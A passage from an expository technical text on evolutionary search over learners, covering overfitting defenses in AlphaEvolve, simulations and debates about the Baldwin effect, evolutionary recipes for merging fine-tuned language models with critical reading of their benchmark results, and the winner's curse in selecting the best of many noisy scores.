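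Overfitting can look like progress throughout a run. Pelleriti and colleagues studied some problems from programming contests, which have a public score and a private one for the final ranking. Two of the four systems overfitted the public score on at least 30 percent of the problems they were scored on. On one contest problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

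Google's AlphaEvolve work used several defenses of differing strength. The strongest ones check the answer exactly. In the matrix experiments, the scorer rounded every number to the nearest whole or half value before testing the recipe, so a program could not benefit from small numerical errors. Restricting what AlphaEvolve can change also works. When it sped up a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini models, it could change only how the routine divides the work, so no edit could make the answers wrong.

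When a goal can't be checked exactly, the remaining defense is to score programs on a range of cases and hold some back. In the Gemini example, half of the matrix shapes were kept out of the search, and the new routine was 23 percent faster on average than the one engineers had written. A wider range of cases helps for the same reason that searching on 100 tasks produced a learner, while searching on one task produced a list of weights. Georgiev and colleagues also got better results when they scored programs on a whole family of related problems. They found that programs generalized better when the language model saw earlier solutions only for small cases, which may leave it less to copy and favor general rules.

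## Selection that acts only on a learner's starting point

An evolved learning program passes its way of learning to its offspring, but not what it learned. Similarly, under Baldwinian inheritance, a network's offspring receive only the weights it had before training. Even so, Baldwinian inheritance can change a population's genes in a way that looks as if learned traits had been inherited.

### The two parts of the Baldwin effect

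Baldwin, Morgan and Osborn proposed the idea independently in 1896. Turney separates two parts of it that later researchers often conflated. First, an animal born without a useful behavior still benefits if it can learn it, so selection can favor genes that are only close to the right ones. Second, learning takes time and energy and can be dangerous (learning to avoid snakes by trial and error, for example), so in a stable environment selection favors animals born with the behavior over those that have to learn it.

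Fernando and colleagues quote a similar account by the biologist John Maynard Smith, who added that the trait can become inborn only if the best thing to learn stays the same from one generation to the next. Turney also warns that learning can slow evolution as well as speed it up.

### One good network in a million

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case. Each individual has a neural network with 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) possible networks is useful. A network with 19 correct connections is as useless as one with none, so without learning, selection cannot favor any network over another until the correct one appears.

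One gene controls each connection and comes in three forms, or alleles. A 1 sets the connection correctly, a 0 sets it wrongly, and a ? leaves it to learning. The population has 1,000 individuals, and each gene starts as 1, 0 or ? with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. An individual gets up to 1,000 guesses. In each guess it sets all its ? connections at random, and it stops if it hits on the good network. Its fitness, in the form given by Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, is

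$$w=1+19\left(1-\frac{g}{1000}\right)$$

where $g$ is the number of guesses it needed. An individual that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with the good network has 20. Fitter individuals mate more often. Each child takes its genes up to a random point from one parent and the rest from the other, and inherits nothing that its parents learned.

An individual with any 0 can never succeed. If an individual has $Q$ learnable genes and the rest are correct, each guess succeeds with probability $1/2^{Q}$, which gives the following averages.

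| Learnable genes | Chance per guess | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 in 8,192 | 11% | 2.11 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% | 7.87 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 86% | 11.65 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 98% | 15.23 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | nearly 100% | 19.39 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | nearly 100% | 19.96 |
| 0 | born with it | not needed | 20 |

An individual with ten learnable genes gains almost 50 percent in fitness if one of them becomes a 1. In *Cooperation as Well as Learning*, Houghton makes the general point that learning gives value to part of a set of genes that would otherwise be useless until the whole set was present.

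The table also shows why the second part of the effect is weak in this model. Replacing the last learnable gene with a 1 raises fitness by only 0.2 percent, because a learner finds one unknown connection in about two guesses. In Hinton and Nowlan's run, the 0s disappeared quickly but the learnable alleles stayed common.

Only about 3 in 1,000 random individuals start with no 0, and those have 13 learnable genes on average. In slightly more than half of starting populations, no individual finds the good network in the first generation. But together the 1,000 individuals can make up to a million guesses per generation, about as many as there are possible networks. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a guess is almost as useful to the search as producing a whole organism and takes far fewer resources.

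### The dispute over what the model showed

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that it could not, because even if the right combination appeared, mating would break it up, leaving fewer than one good child on average.

Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, showed that this argument is wrong. Suppose a child gets the first part of its genes from a good individual and the last $i$ from a random mate. If each of the mate's genes is right with probability 1/2, the child is also good with probability $1/2^{i}$, which averages about 1/19 over the 19 places where the genes can be cut. The good individual has a fitness of 20, so it has about 20 children as the first parent and about 20 as the second, and about two of these children are good. The combination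 therefore spreads exponentially once it appears. In simulations without learning, the good genes took over the whole population in 17.2 percent of runs, after 174 generations on average.

These simulations started with half the alleles correct, whereas Hinton and Nowlan started with a quarter. The chance that a random individual has all 20 right is 1 in $2^{20}$ with the first mixture and 1 in $2^{40}$ with the second. Fontanari and Santos went back to the original mixture and ran the model until the population was uniform. With learning, the correct alleles took over in 16.7 percent of runs. They extrapolated from easier starting mixtures to estimate that the chance without learning is about 1 in 10 million. They also pointed out that Hinton and Nowlan's run had shown only that selection favors learning, since inborn alleles never replaced the learnable ones.

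The size of the gap depends on how one treats a learnable gene in an individual that cannot learn. Fontanari and Santos in effect treat it as wrong. One could instead give it a fixed random setting, which would be right half the time. Correct alleles would then start at a frequency of 0.5, as in the 2014 simulations, and the population without learning would succeed about as often as the one with it (17.2 percent without, 16.7 percent with). It would also succeed sooner, in 174 generations rather than 2,026, and without the million guesses per generation. Learning clearly does let individuals find the good network long before all their genes are right.

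### Too little learning and too much

The limit of 1,000 guesses was also higher than ideal for making the trait inborn. Fontanari and Santos found that the best limit for 20 genes is about 250. With fewer guesses, almost no individuals find the answer, and with more, individuals with several learnable genes do nearly as well as those born with it. When each individual could inherit its own limit, selection raised the limit, because a higher one helps the individual even when it makes the population less likely to fix the right genes.

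Keesing and Stork, in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, found the same pattern with networks that learn from examples. They evolved 200 small networks to recognize the first five letters of the alphabet in 9-by-9-pixel images. A 490-bit genotype set each network's starting weights, and the network then trained on some examples. Its fitness was the number of letters it classified correctly. Offspring inherited the genes but not the changes made by training.

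The networks' performance at birth was used to measure what evolution had put into the genes. After 100 generations, populations with a moderate amount of training performed best at birth. With 500 training examples each, every network classified all the letters perfectly, so selection could not favor good genes over bad ones and evolution was slowest.

The genes improved even faster when each network received a random number of examples between 0 and 40 than when each received exactly 20. Some networks with poor genes then got too little training to make up for them, so there was always some pressure toward better genes. Keesing and Stork report that evolution with 20 examples each did twice as well as evolution without learning, and evolution with a varied number did four times as well.

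### Starting weights for a family of tasks

In these experiments, every generation faced the same problem, so a starting point could already contain the solution. Fernando and colleagues at DeepMind used the Baldwin effect where this was not possible. Each candidate faced several tasks drawn from a family and had only a few gradient steps to adapt to each one, so the best starting point was one from which the network could quickly learn any of them.

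An existing method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), finds such a starting point by gradient descent. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L_T(\theta'_T)\big],\qquad \theta'_T=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_T(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the starting point, $T$ is a task, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate for adapting to it. For one task, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $(I-\alpha\nabla^{2}L_T(\theta))\,\nabla L_T(\theta'_T)$, which includes second derivatives of the loss. Computing these becomes harder with each additional step of adaptation, and every part of the process must be differentiable. Evolution needs only the score after adaptation, so it can use any number of steps and can also evolve settings that have no gradient.

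#### Sine waves

Each task in the first family was to fit a sine wave with a random height and phase from ten points. Each candidate took five gradient steps on each of 25 waves, and its fitness was its error on ten other points from each wave. Fernando and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm with a population of 100 and an evolution strategy with a population of 25, and both performed about as well as MAML.

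Each generation used the same data as one MAML update, but trained 25 or 100 candidates on it. Fernando and colleagues say that MAML uses data more efficiently in simple cases, so evolution's advantage is its generality.

The evolved network fitted a new sine wave within a few steps, faster than a network that had simply trained on many waves, which is evidence of learning to learn. It also produced a sine wave before any training, but this is weaker evidence, because a network that could not learn would evolve to produce something similar. Its best output would be the average of all the waves, which for these ranges of heights and phases is itself a sine wave with a height of about 1.6.

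#### The running cheetah

The other two families used a simulated cheetah, which had to work out its task from its reward alone. In one, it had to run at a target speed that rose by 0.2 with each episode. In the other, it had to run forward and backward in alternate episodes. Each candidate's fitness was its total reward over ten episodes of 30 simulated seconds, and the population was 500. Evolution also set the learning rate and the 12 combinations of motor forces the cheetah could choose from.

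| Place | Target speed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Lamarckian | Baldwinian |
| Middle | Baldwinian | Darwinian (no learning) |
| Worst | Darwinian (no learning) | Lamarckian |

Under Lamarckian inheritance, the cheetah kept its trained weights from one episode to the next and passed on the final ones. This suited the speed task, since a cheetah that has just learned to run at 1.0 needs only a small change to run at 1.2. In the direction task, the cheetah had just learned the opposite of what it needed next, and the Lamarckian cheetahs learned only to run backward. Under Baldwinian inheritance, the weights returned to the inherited starting point before every episode, and the cheetahs learned to run in both directions.

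Fernando and colleagues conclude that Baldwinian inheritance is better when tasks vary widely or change quickly, and Lamarckian inheritance when tasks are similar. This is plausible, but the evidence for the direction task comes from five evolutionary runs, two Baldwinian, two Lamarckian and one Darwinian. The two methods also differed in whether weights carried over between episodes, which could matter as much as what the offspring inherited. Shuffling the order of the target speeds would show how much the Lamarckian advantage relied on the small steps between them.

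The evolved learning rates fit the explanation. On the direction task, they rose to between 0.005 and 0.01 under Baldwinian inheritance and fell to 0.00001 under Lamarckian inheritance. No fixed behavior could do well in both kinds of episode, so Baldwinian evolution made the cheetahs faster learners rather than giving them an innate tendency to run in one direction.

Population-based training also passes on trained weights, and Fernando and colleagues note that it gives no incentive to find weights that adapt easily to many tasks.

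### Evolution strategies in place of second derivatives

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) points out that MAML, too, discards the weights it trains on each task, so it makes the same Baldwin-type separation without a population. Song, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *ES-MAML*, combine the two approaches. They keep a single starting point $\theta$, make $n$ copies of it with random noise $\sigma g_i$ added to the weights, and let each copy adapt to a task. Then they update

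$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\beta}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i\,g_i$$

where $f_i$ is the reward that copy $i$ earns after adapting and $\beta$ is the step size. This moves the starting point toward the copies that did well. It needs no second derivatives, which are hard to estimate in reinforcement learning. According to Song and colleagues, the original MAML program estimated them incorrectly.

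Each copy could practice on its task for only a few episodes. With five episodes of 200 steps, ordinary MAML learns from 1,000 actions, while the evolution-strategies version learns from only five numbers, the total reward of each episode. It still did about as well or better on tasks of running forward or backward, and its results were more stable. Ordinary MAML generally did better on tasks with a target speed.

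The inner loop can also adapt without gradients. Song and colleagues took a task in which an agent had to find which corner of a square gave a reward, and added heavy penalties for going to a wrong corner. Adapting with estimated gradients then worked badly, because a noisy step could make the agent much worse. Hill climbing still worked, because it keeps a change only if the reward rises.

### How inherited learning can trap a search

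Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, show mathematically how Lamarckian evolution can get stuck, as the cheetahs did running backward. In their problem, a candidate is a string of $n$ zeros and ones, divided into blocks of length $k$. The score rises with the number of consecutive all-ones blocks, starting from the left. But in the first block that isn't all ones, every zero adds a little to the score. If that block is all zeros, it is a trap, because changing any one of its digits lowers the score.

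Suppose a population has reached the block 0000, and the inner loop is a local search that changes one digit at a time as long as the score rises.

- Without learning, a mutation must change all four zeros to ones at once.
- With Lamarckian inheritance, a mutation must change three at once, after which local search changes the last. If a mutation changes only one or two, local search turns them back into zeros and the offspring inherit 0000.
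- With Baldwinian inheritance, 0001 and 0011 score the same as 0000, because local search leads back to 0000 from each of them. But the offspring keep the mutated digits, so the genotype can drift from 0000 to 0001 to 0011 without losing fitness. One more change gives 0111, from which local search reaches 1111.

For blocks of length $k$, the expected number of generations grows as $n^{k+1}$ without learning, $n^{k}$ with Lamarckian inheritance and $n^{2}$ with Baldwinian inheritance. If each local search step takes $n$ evaluations, the total evaluations grow as $n^{k+1}$, $n^{k+1}$ and $n^{4}$ respectively, so Baldwinian inheritance needs the fewest only when blocks have at least four digits.

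Benito and colleagues also compared the methods on two standard problems about networks of points and links. The first is to find the largest set of points with no links between them. On one group of large random networks, the average set had 30.7 points without learning, 37.8 with Lamarckian inheritance and 42.1 with Baldwinian inheritance, while a specialized program averaged 45.6. The second is to divide the points into two groups with as many links as possible between them, and the two forms of inheritance did about equally well on it. Each method was limited to 40,000 evaluations, but local search did not count toward the limit, so the comparison favors the methods that learn.

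*Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) also finds that the better form of inheritance depends on the problem. In a changing environment, it depends on whether the best way to control a robot in one setting conflicts with the best way in another, and on how well the robot can anticipate the next setting. With only one task, the choice may hardly matter. In *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, networks that adjusted their weights while controlling simulated machines did about equally well under both forms of inheritance.

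### Learning faster without knowing more

The first part of the Baldwin effect can occur without the second. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, evolved the starting weights of networks that learned which attributes belong to which plants and animals. Over 4,000 generations, the networks' performance before training did not improve and at times worsened, but the number of passes over the data they needed to learn the task fell from 1,597 to 148.

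The saving applies only to the final round of training, since evolution had already trained whole populations for thousands of generations. Part of the saving may come from mutation alone. Adding random noise to the weights in every generation tends to make them larger, and networks that start with very small weights often learn slowly at first. Evolving a population with the same mutations but randomly chosen parents would show how much selection contributed.

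A genotype can also describe a learner's starting point without listing its weights. *Evolutionary Optimization of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) evolves networks that solve equations from physics. It uses CMA-ES to adjust the average and spread of the random starting weights in 18 parts of the network, and each new network draws its own weights. Lamarckian inheritance would be difficult here, as with Turney's decision trees, because the genotype does not correspond directly to what the individual learns. Hinton and Nowlan had foreseen this problem for any genotype of this kind.

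How much inheritance seems to help also depends on the control. Wu and colleagues simulated individuals that compete for food, and let parents pass on part of what they had learned about when to rest, eat or reproduce. The population filled its space in all 20 runs. It did so in none of 20 runs when the inherited changes were random but of the same size, and in 2 when they were shuffled versions of the learned changes. But with a better control, which randomized the preferred action only in situations where parents had learned something, it succeeded in 18 of 20. Learned changes still filled the space faster, taking an average of 2,290 rounds against 7,160. When the researchers erased newborns' inherited preferences, only 6 of 20 populations succeeded, and letting newborns learn faster made up for much of the loss.

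## Evolving recipes for merging language models

Developers have published thousands of fine-tuned language models, which are general models trained further on a language, a subject or a style. Evolutionary model merging searches for a good way to combine a few of these into one. The search requires no further gradient descent, so scoring a candidate merge takes only as long as having it answer a set of questions.

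### Why the weights can be combined

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a useless network. The hidden units in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, so the unit that responds to edges may be first in one network and third in the other. Averaging then combines unrelated units.

Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly avoid this problem. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that each unit keeps the role it had in the base model, and that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way. The fine-tuned models therefore tend to stay in one low region of the loss, and the loss stays low along the straight line between them. For two models,

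$$L\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big)\le\frac{L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)}{2}+\frac{c}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

where $c$ is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves. The last term is small when the models are close together. This only limits the damage, and does not imply that the average is better than either model. A reason to hope for more comes from Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, who argues that the change fine-tuning makes to the weights is approximately a gradient. Adding the changes from several models then resembles training on all their tasks at once.

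### Ways to merge

The simplest merge is a weighted average, $\theta_{\text{new}}=\lambda\theta_1+(1-\lambda)\theta_2$. Task arithmetic works with changes from the base model instead. The task vector of model $k$ is $\tau_k=\theta_k-\theta_{\text{base}}$, and the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_k\lambda_k\tau_k$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ need not add up to 1.

Two refinements try to reduce interference between the models. TIES sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, finds the overall direction of change for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose a weight changed by +6, +3 and −5 thousandths in three models. The plain average is +1.3. Because the total is positive, TIES drops the −5 and averages the other two to get +4.5. DARE sets a random fraction $p$ of each task vector to zero and divides the rest by $1-p$,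 so the expected change stays the same. With $p=0.9$, it keeps a tenth of the changes and multiplies them by ten.

A recipe that combines DARE and TIES needs a weight and a density for each source model. The density is the fraction of the model's changes to keep. Hobbyists usually set both values by trial and error.

### Six numbers and a path through the layers

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, used evolution for this job. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, they set out to build a model that solves math problems in Japanese. They merged a Japanese model, Shisa Gamma, with two English math models, WizardMath and Abel. All three came from the same base model, Mistral-7B, which has seven billion weights.

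One search tuned the mixing weights. Giving different layers their own settings brought no notable improvement, so the reported merge has one weight and one density per source, six numbers in all. CMA-ES evolved these over 1,000 trials. The researchers' formula for population size gives nine candidates per generation, or about 110 generations. Each candidate's fitness was the share of 1,069 math questions it answered correctly.

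In the winning recipe, the three weights were similar and added up to nearly 2, so the merge amplified the sources' changes instead of averaging them. The Japanese model had by far the highest density. Akiba and colleagues think this is because it had trained on 100 billion tokens (word pieces) of Japanese text, which left more information in its changes and made them harder to thin out.

The other search kept the weights fixed and changed the order of the layers. The researchers lined up three copies of the 64 layers from two 32-layer models and used CMA-ES to choose whether to use or skip each of the 192 slots. They also evolved scaling factors for the values that pass from one layer to another, since a layer may receive inputs unlike those it trained on. The search ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates. The resulting model has about ten billion weights, more than either source model,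 because it uses layers from both.

### Results

The test was the Japanese part of MGSM, a set of 250 translated math questions. The last column is an average over nine general tests of Japanese, one of which also covers math.

| Model | Japanese math (%) | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (source) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (source) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (source) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES, settings from a tutorial | 4.4 | 63.7 |
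| DARE with TIES, settings from a tutorial | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best fine-tuned source | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Evolved layer path | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Evolved mixing weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved weights, then layer path | 55.2 | 66.2 |

A score near 52 percent on 250 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.52\times0.48/250}\approx0.032$, or about three points. The evolved weights beat the unoptimized merge by 42 questions (about 17 points), far too many to be luck, and the best fine-tuned source by 22 (about 9 points).

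Adding the layer search to the evolved weights produced only eight more correct answers, about one standard error. Unlike the other scores, this one was also selected as the best after the researchers tried all the orders of the two models. The order matters a great deal (in a version with 13-billion-weight sources, one order scored 12.8 and the other 23.2), so the eight extra answers could easily be chance.

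The table doesn't include a random search for comparison. The unoptimized merges used one tutorial's settings, and the fine-tuning consisted of 18 runs (three sources, two methods and three learning rates), while evolution tested 1,000 candidates. With only six numbers to tune, the best of 1,000 random recipes would probably do well too. The results show that tuning a recipe is worthwhile, but not that evolution tunes it better than random search.

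Akiba and colleagues also added irrelevant source models, such as ones for German, Arabic and biomedicine. Accuracy was 50.0 percent with none, 48.4 with four and 40.8 with eight. The search could give an irrelevant model almost no weight, so the drop probably reflects the difficulty of searching a larger space. This suggests that part of the result came from people choosing three good source models.

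### What the fitness measured

An answer counted as correct only if its final number was right and its text was in Japanese. WizardMath scores 83.2 percent on the English version of these questions but 18.4 percent on the Japanese test, so much of the search's task was to make existing math skills usable in Japanese. Akiba and colleagues examined the questions that the 13-billion-weight version answered correctly only after a layer search, and found that the math model had already reasoned through some of them correctly, but in English.

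This is a legitimate goal, and the merge may do more than a translator could. The merged model correctly answered a question that required knowing the date of Setsubun, a Japanese festival, while WizardMath got it wrong even when asked in English. But the jump from 30 to 52 percent is not good evidence of a large gain in mathematical ability.

#### Contaminated questions

The math questions come from GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems with separate training and test questions. Akiba and colleagues tried measuring fitness on a translation of the training questions, but the scores were inaccurate because open math models had already trained on those questions. A recipe could score well by preserving answers those models had memorized.

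The 250 MGSM questions are translations of the first 250 GSM8K test questions, and the search used the other 1,069. The two sets don't overlap, so the MGSM score is a held-out score, and the search tuned only six numbers, too few to plausibly store 1,069 answers. But GSM8K is no longer a clean test for the evolved model, and the two sets are so alike that success on MGSM is weak evidence of ability in other kinds of math. The training data for both math models is also private, so outsiders can't check whether it included the test questions.

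#### Abilities outside the score

Selecting for math performance did not preserve other abilities. On JNLI, a test of judging whether one Japanese sentence follows from another, the model with evolved weights scored 65.7, compared with 72.1 for the Japanese source model. Adding the layer search lowered the score to 50.3. The layer search raised the score by three points on the test that resembled its fitness measure but lowered the general average by four.

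The merged model also improved at abilities that the search did not score. On JSQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the evolved weights reached 89.5, while the best of the three source models reached 84.6. Fine-tuning on the same 1,069 questions mostly lowered the general average, in one case from 56.5 to 37.5. A recipe with six numbers can only produce mixtures of its source models, which probably limits how much it can damage their abilities.

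### Cheaper scoring

Generating the answers takes nearly all the compute in such a search. By the estimate of Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, repeating the 1,000 trials on one consumer graphics card would take more than a month. Their method has each candidate answer only about 2 percent of the questions and predicts the rest with item response theory, a statistical model from the scoring of school tests. The probability that a model with ability $\gamma$ answers question $i$ correctly is

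$$P_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_i\cdot\gamma-\beta_i)}}$$

where $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty and $\alpha_i$ describes the abilities it calls for. The researchers estimate $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ from public results of other models, and each source's ability from its answers to the full set. They then assume that a merged model's ability is a weighted sum of its sources' abilities. A few answers are enough to estimate the weights.

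This cuts the compute for scoring by a factor of 50, but the merged model is somewhat less accurate on the Japanese task than one found by searching with all the questions. In another experiment, Mencattini and colleagues merged four models for different languages and tested the merged model on ARC, a set of science questions. It beat each of the original models in that model's own language, by 4 points in English, 8 in Italian, 11 in German and 19 in Dutch.

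To check whether a search on so few questions would overfit to them, they merged an Italian model with itself and found no gain. I find this only partly reassuring, because such merges differ little from each other and so give the search little to select from. They also offer a proof that the best score on the small set stays close to the best score on the full one. The proof assumes a limit on the average error for any given candidate, but the search favors candidates whose error raises their score, so the limit need not hold for the one it selects.

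*Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) maps accuracy across a slice of possible merges and finds several peaks, some of which fit the particular questions used to measure accuracy while others generalize. An optimizer that follows several peaks at once did much better than one that follows a single peak when both started from a good recipe, but worse when both started from a bad one.

Another way to save compute is Bayesian optimization. According to Song and Zheng's survey, it needs far fewer evaluations than evolutionary search, which is plausible when only a few numbers need tuning. *AP-BMM* (2025) uses it to find merged models that trade capability against cost, and *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) also applies it to several goals at once. CMA-ES has remained common partly through habit. *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024) justifies choosing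 it by its earlier success, including for Akiba and colleagues, and its few settings. *Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization* (2025) aims to reduce the compute needed for direct comparisons, much as NAS-Bench-101 did for architecture search.

### Evolving a population of merged models

CMA-ES passes on only a distribution over recipes. Another approach keeps the merged models themselves as the population and merges them again. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, also from Sakana AI, combined this with a fitness measure that rewards unusual strengths. When answers are simply right or wrong, the fitness of model $\theta$ is

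$$f(\theta)=\sum_{j}\frac{s_j(\theta)}{\sum_k s_j(\theta_k)}$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if a model gets question $j$ right and 0 otherwise, and the lower sum runs over the population. A question that only one of 15 models can answer is worth a full point to it, while one that all 15 can answer is worth a fifteenth of a point to each. The program picks one parent by this fitness and favors a partner that succeeds where the first fails. It then mixes the two in one ratio up to a random point in the list of weights and in the reverse ratio after it.

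The researchers merged a math model with one trained on agent tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website. Each search used 1,000 evaluations, and the scores are averages over three runs.

| Model | Math (%) | Web shopping (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math source | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Agent source | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| CMA-ES, one ratio per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Plain genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
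| New method without the random split point | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| New method | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

The new method has the best average, but its merged model lost nearly half of the math source model's accuracy. Storing both source models and choosing between them would work much better.

Abrantes and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES did badly because it had to mix whole layers, but that can't be the main reason, since their own method still scored 61.2 without the flexible split point. The starting point may matter more, because the genetic methods began with both source models in the population and could build on the strong agent model. The search also used GSM8K training questions, the kind that Akiba and colleagues had rejected as contaminated. This may have made the math model look better during the search than it was, although the scores in the table come from test questions.

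### Recent searches against simple merges

In *EvoGM*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) replace random mutation with a small neural network that learns to turn poor recipes into good ones. After each round, the best merged models become the sources for the next. The researchers merged ten versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested the merged models on eight tasks that the sources had not trained on, with 200 questions per task for selection and 1,000 for testing.

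Their published averages for a single all-purpose model mix the selection scores with the test scores. Averaging only the test scores gives the following.

| Method | A separate merge for each task (%) | One merge for all tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no merging | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Task arithmetic, no search | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| CMA-ES | 38.4 | 34.9 |
| EvoGM | 41.9 | 35.5 |

Search helped a good deal when it could specialize the merge for one task, but it beat plain task arithmetic by less than a point when one model had to handle every task. Using the best source model for each task gave an average score of 37.3, higher than any all-purpose merge, but this requires switching models between tasks.

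These figures also allow a rough check on overfitting. The separate merges scored lower on the test questions than on the selection questions, by an average of 6.4 points with CMA-ES and 7.7 with EvoGM. The base model's score fell by 5.2 points without any selection, so most of the drop comes from differences between the two sets of questions. On MMLU-Pro, all the selection scores are multiples of 1/70, so the selection set probably had only 70 questions. EvoGM scored 42.9 percent on those questions and 22.4 percent on the test questions, slightly below task arithmetic's test score of 23.4 percent.

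*Model Merging to Evolution* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a merged model and evolves its weights directly, using the same kind of update as *ES-MAML*, with ten noisy copies in each of ten rounds. The method scored best on 9 of 12 datasets against rivals that included Akiba and colleagues' search. It is hard to tell what the evolution contributed, because the ablation experiments never test the merge without the noise phase.

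They also report that the evolved model solved some questions that all ten source models had failed, including 14 percent of such questions on ARC's harder set. Most of these multiple-choice questions have four options, so random guessing would solve about 25 percent. The result is no evidence of a new ability.

### Merging whatever is available

Akiba and colleagues chose sources with complementary skills. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, instead tested merging whatever fine-tuned models were available. For each of four base models, they merged random subsets of 12 public fine-tuned versions, using six methods with fixed settings, and measured average accuracy on 16 benchmarks.

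Only task arithmetic reliably improved accuracy. Using it to merge all 12 versions raised accuracy by about one point over the base model, while TIES added 0.13 points. Two methods that move the weights much further from the base lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 5.4 points. Only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions beat their base model on these general tests, so a merge of several can outperform a typical one.

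Hitit and colleagues also report that merging beat the best single version for three of the four base models. I would not rely on this result, because in the same table up to 75 percent of the single versions also beat the supposed best one, which is impossible.

The study measured general ability, so its small gains do not contradict the large ones in Japanese math. In that case, each source model lacked a skill that another had, and scoring well required both skills.

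### Leaderboards and inherited faults

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranks public models on a fixed set of benchmarks, and Mencattini and colleagues estimated that about 30 percent of its entries were merged models. Akiba and colleagues describe Maxime Labonne's Automerger, which picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them with random settings. If the merged model scored well enough, it entered the top 20 and could become a parent in later merges.

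Akiba and colleagues predicted that this would produce models that overfit the leaderboard's benchmarks. They did not test the prediction, but the design makes it likely, because the process selects and scores models on the same public questions and has no held-out score. This matters less for Labonne's stated aim, which was mainly to collect data about merging.

A merged model can also inherit faults that the search's benchmarks don't measure. Akiba and colleagues saw some incoherent answers from their merged models, and warn that the models may make false statements because the work included no instruction tuning or alignment. Jiang and colleagues add that bias, private information and unsafe behavior could pass from a source model to a merged one. A search that selects only for math accuracy would not remove these faults, and would keep them if they came with better math.

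Legal restrictions on a source model also apply to the merged model. WizardMath's license allows only noncommercial research, so Akiba and colleagues had to release their main model on the same terms. They then repeated the search with Arithmo2, a freely licensed math model, instead of WizardMath. The new merge scored 52.4 percent on the 250 questions, compared with 52.0 percent for the original.

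## How much of a winner's score is luck

An outer loop that keeps the highest of many noisy scores selects for luck as well as quality, an effect called the winner's curse. Luck may explain the eight extra answers that Akiba and colleagues gained from their second merging search, and why Metoyer's CMA-ES finalists scored lower on fresh seeds. A short calculation gives the average size of this effect.

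Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described it for business decisions. Suppose three options are equally good, and the estimate of each one's value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 too high on average. The bias shrinks when the options really differ, because luck then decides the winner less often. According to Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, it is 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they lie two apart. (Their original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in the simulation.)

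### The share of an advantage that is real

Let a candidate's measured score be $m=q+\varepsilon$. Its true quality $q$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ across the population, and the error $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and standard deviation $e$. If both follow bell curves, the expected quality of a candidate that scored $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid m]=\mu+h^2(m-\mu),\qquad h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

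Animal breeders use the same relation, called the breeder's equation, to predict how much of the parents' advantage over the herd will appear in their offspring. For an outer loop, $h^2$ is the expected share of a candidate's measured advantage that is real.

On average, the best of $K$ measured scores lies $\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$ above the mean, where $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve. The winner's true advantage is $h^2$ times as large, and the rest is overstatement:

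$$\text{overstatement}=(1-h^2)\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}=\frac{\kappa_K\,e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

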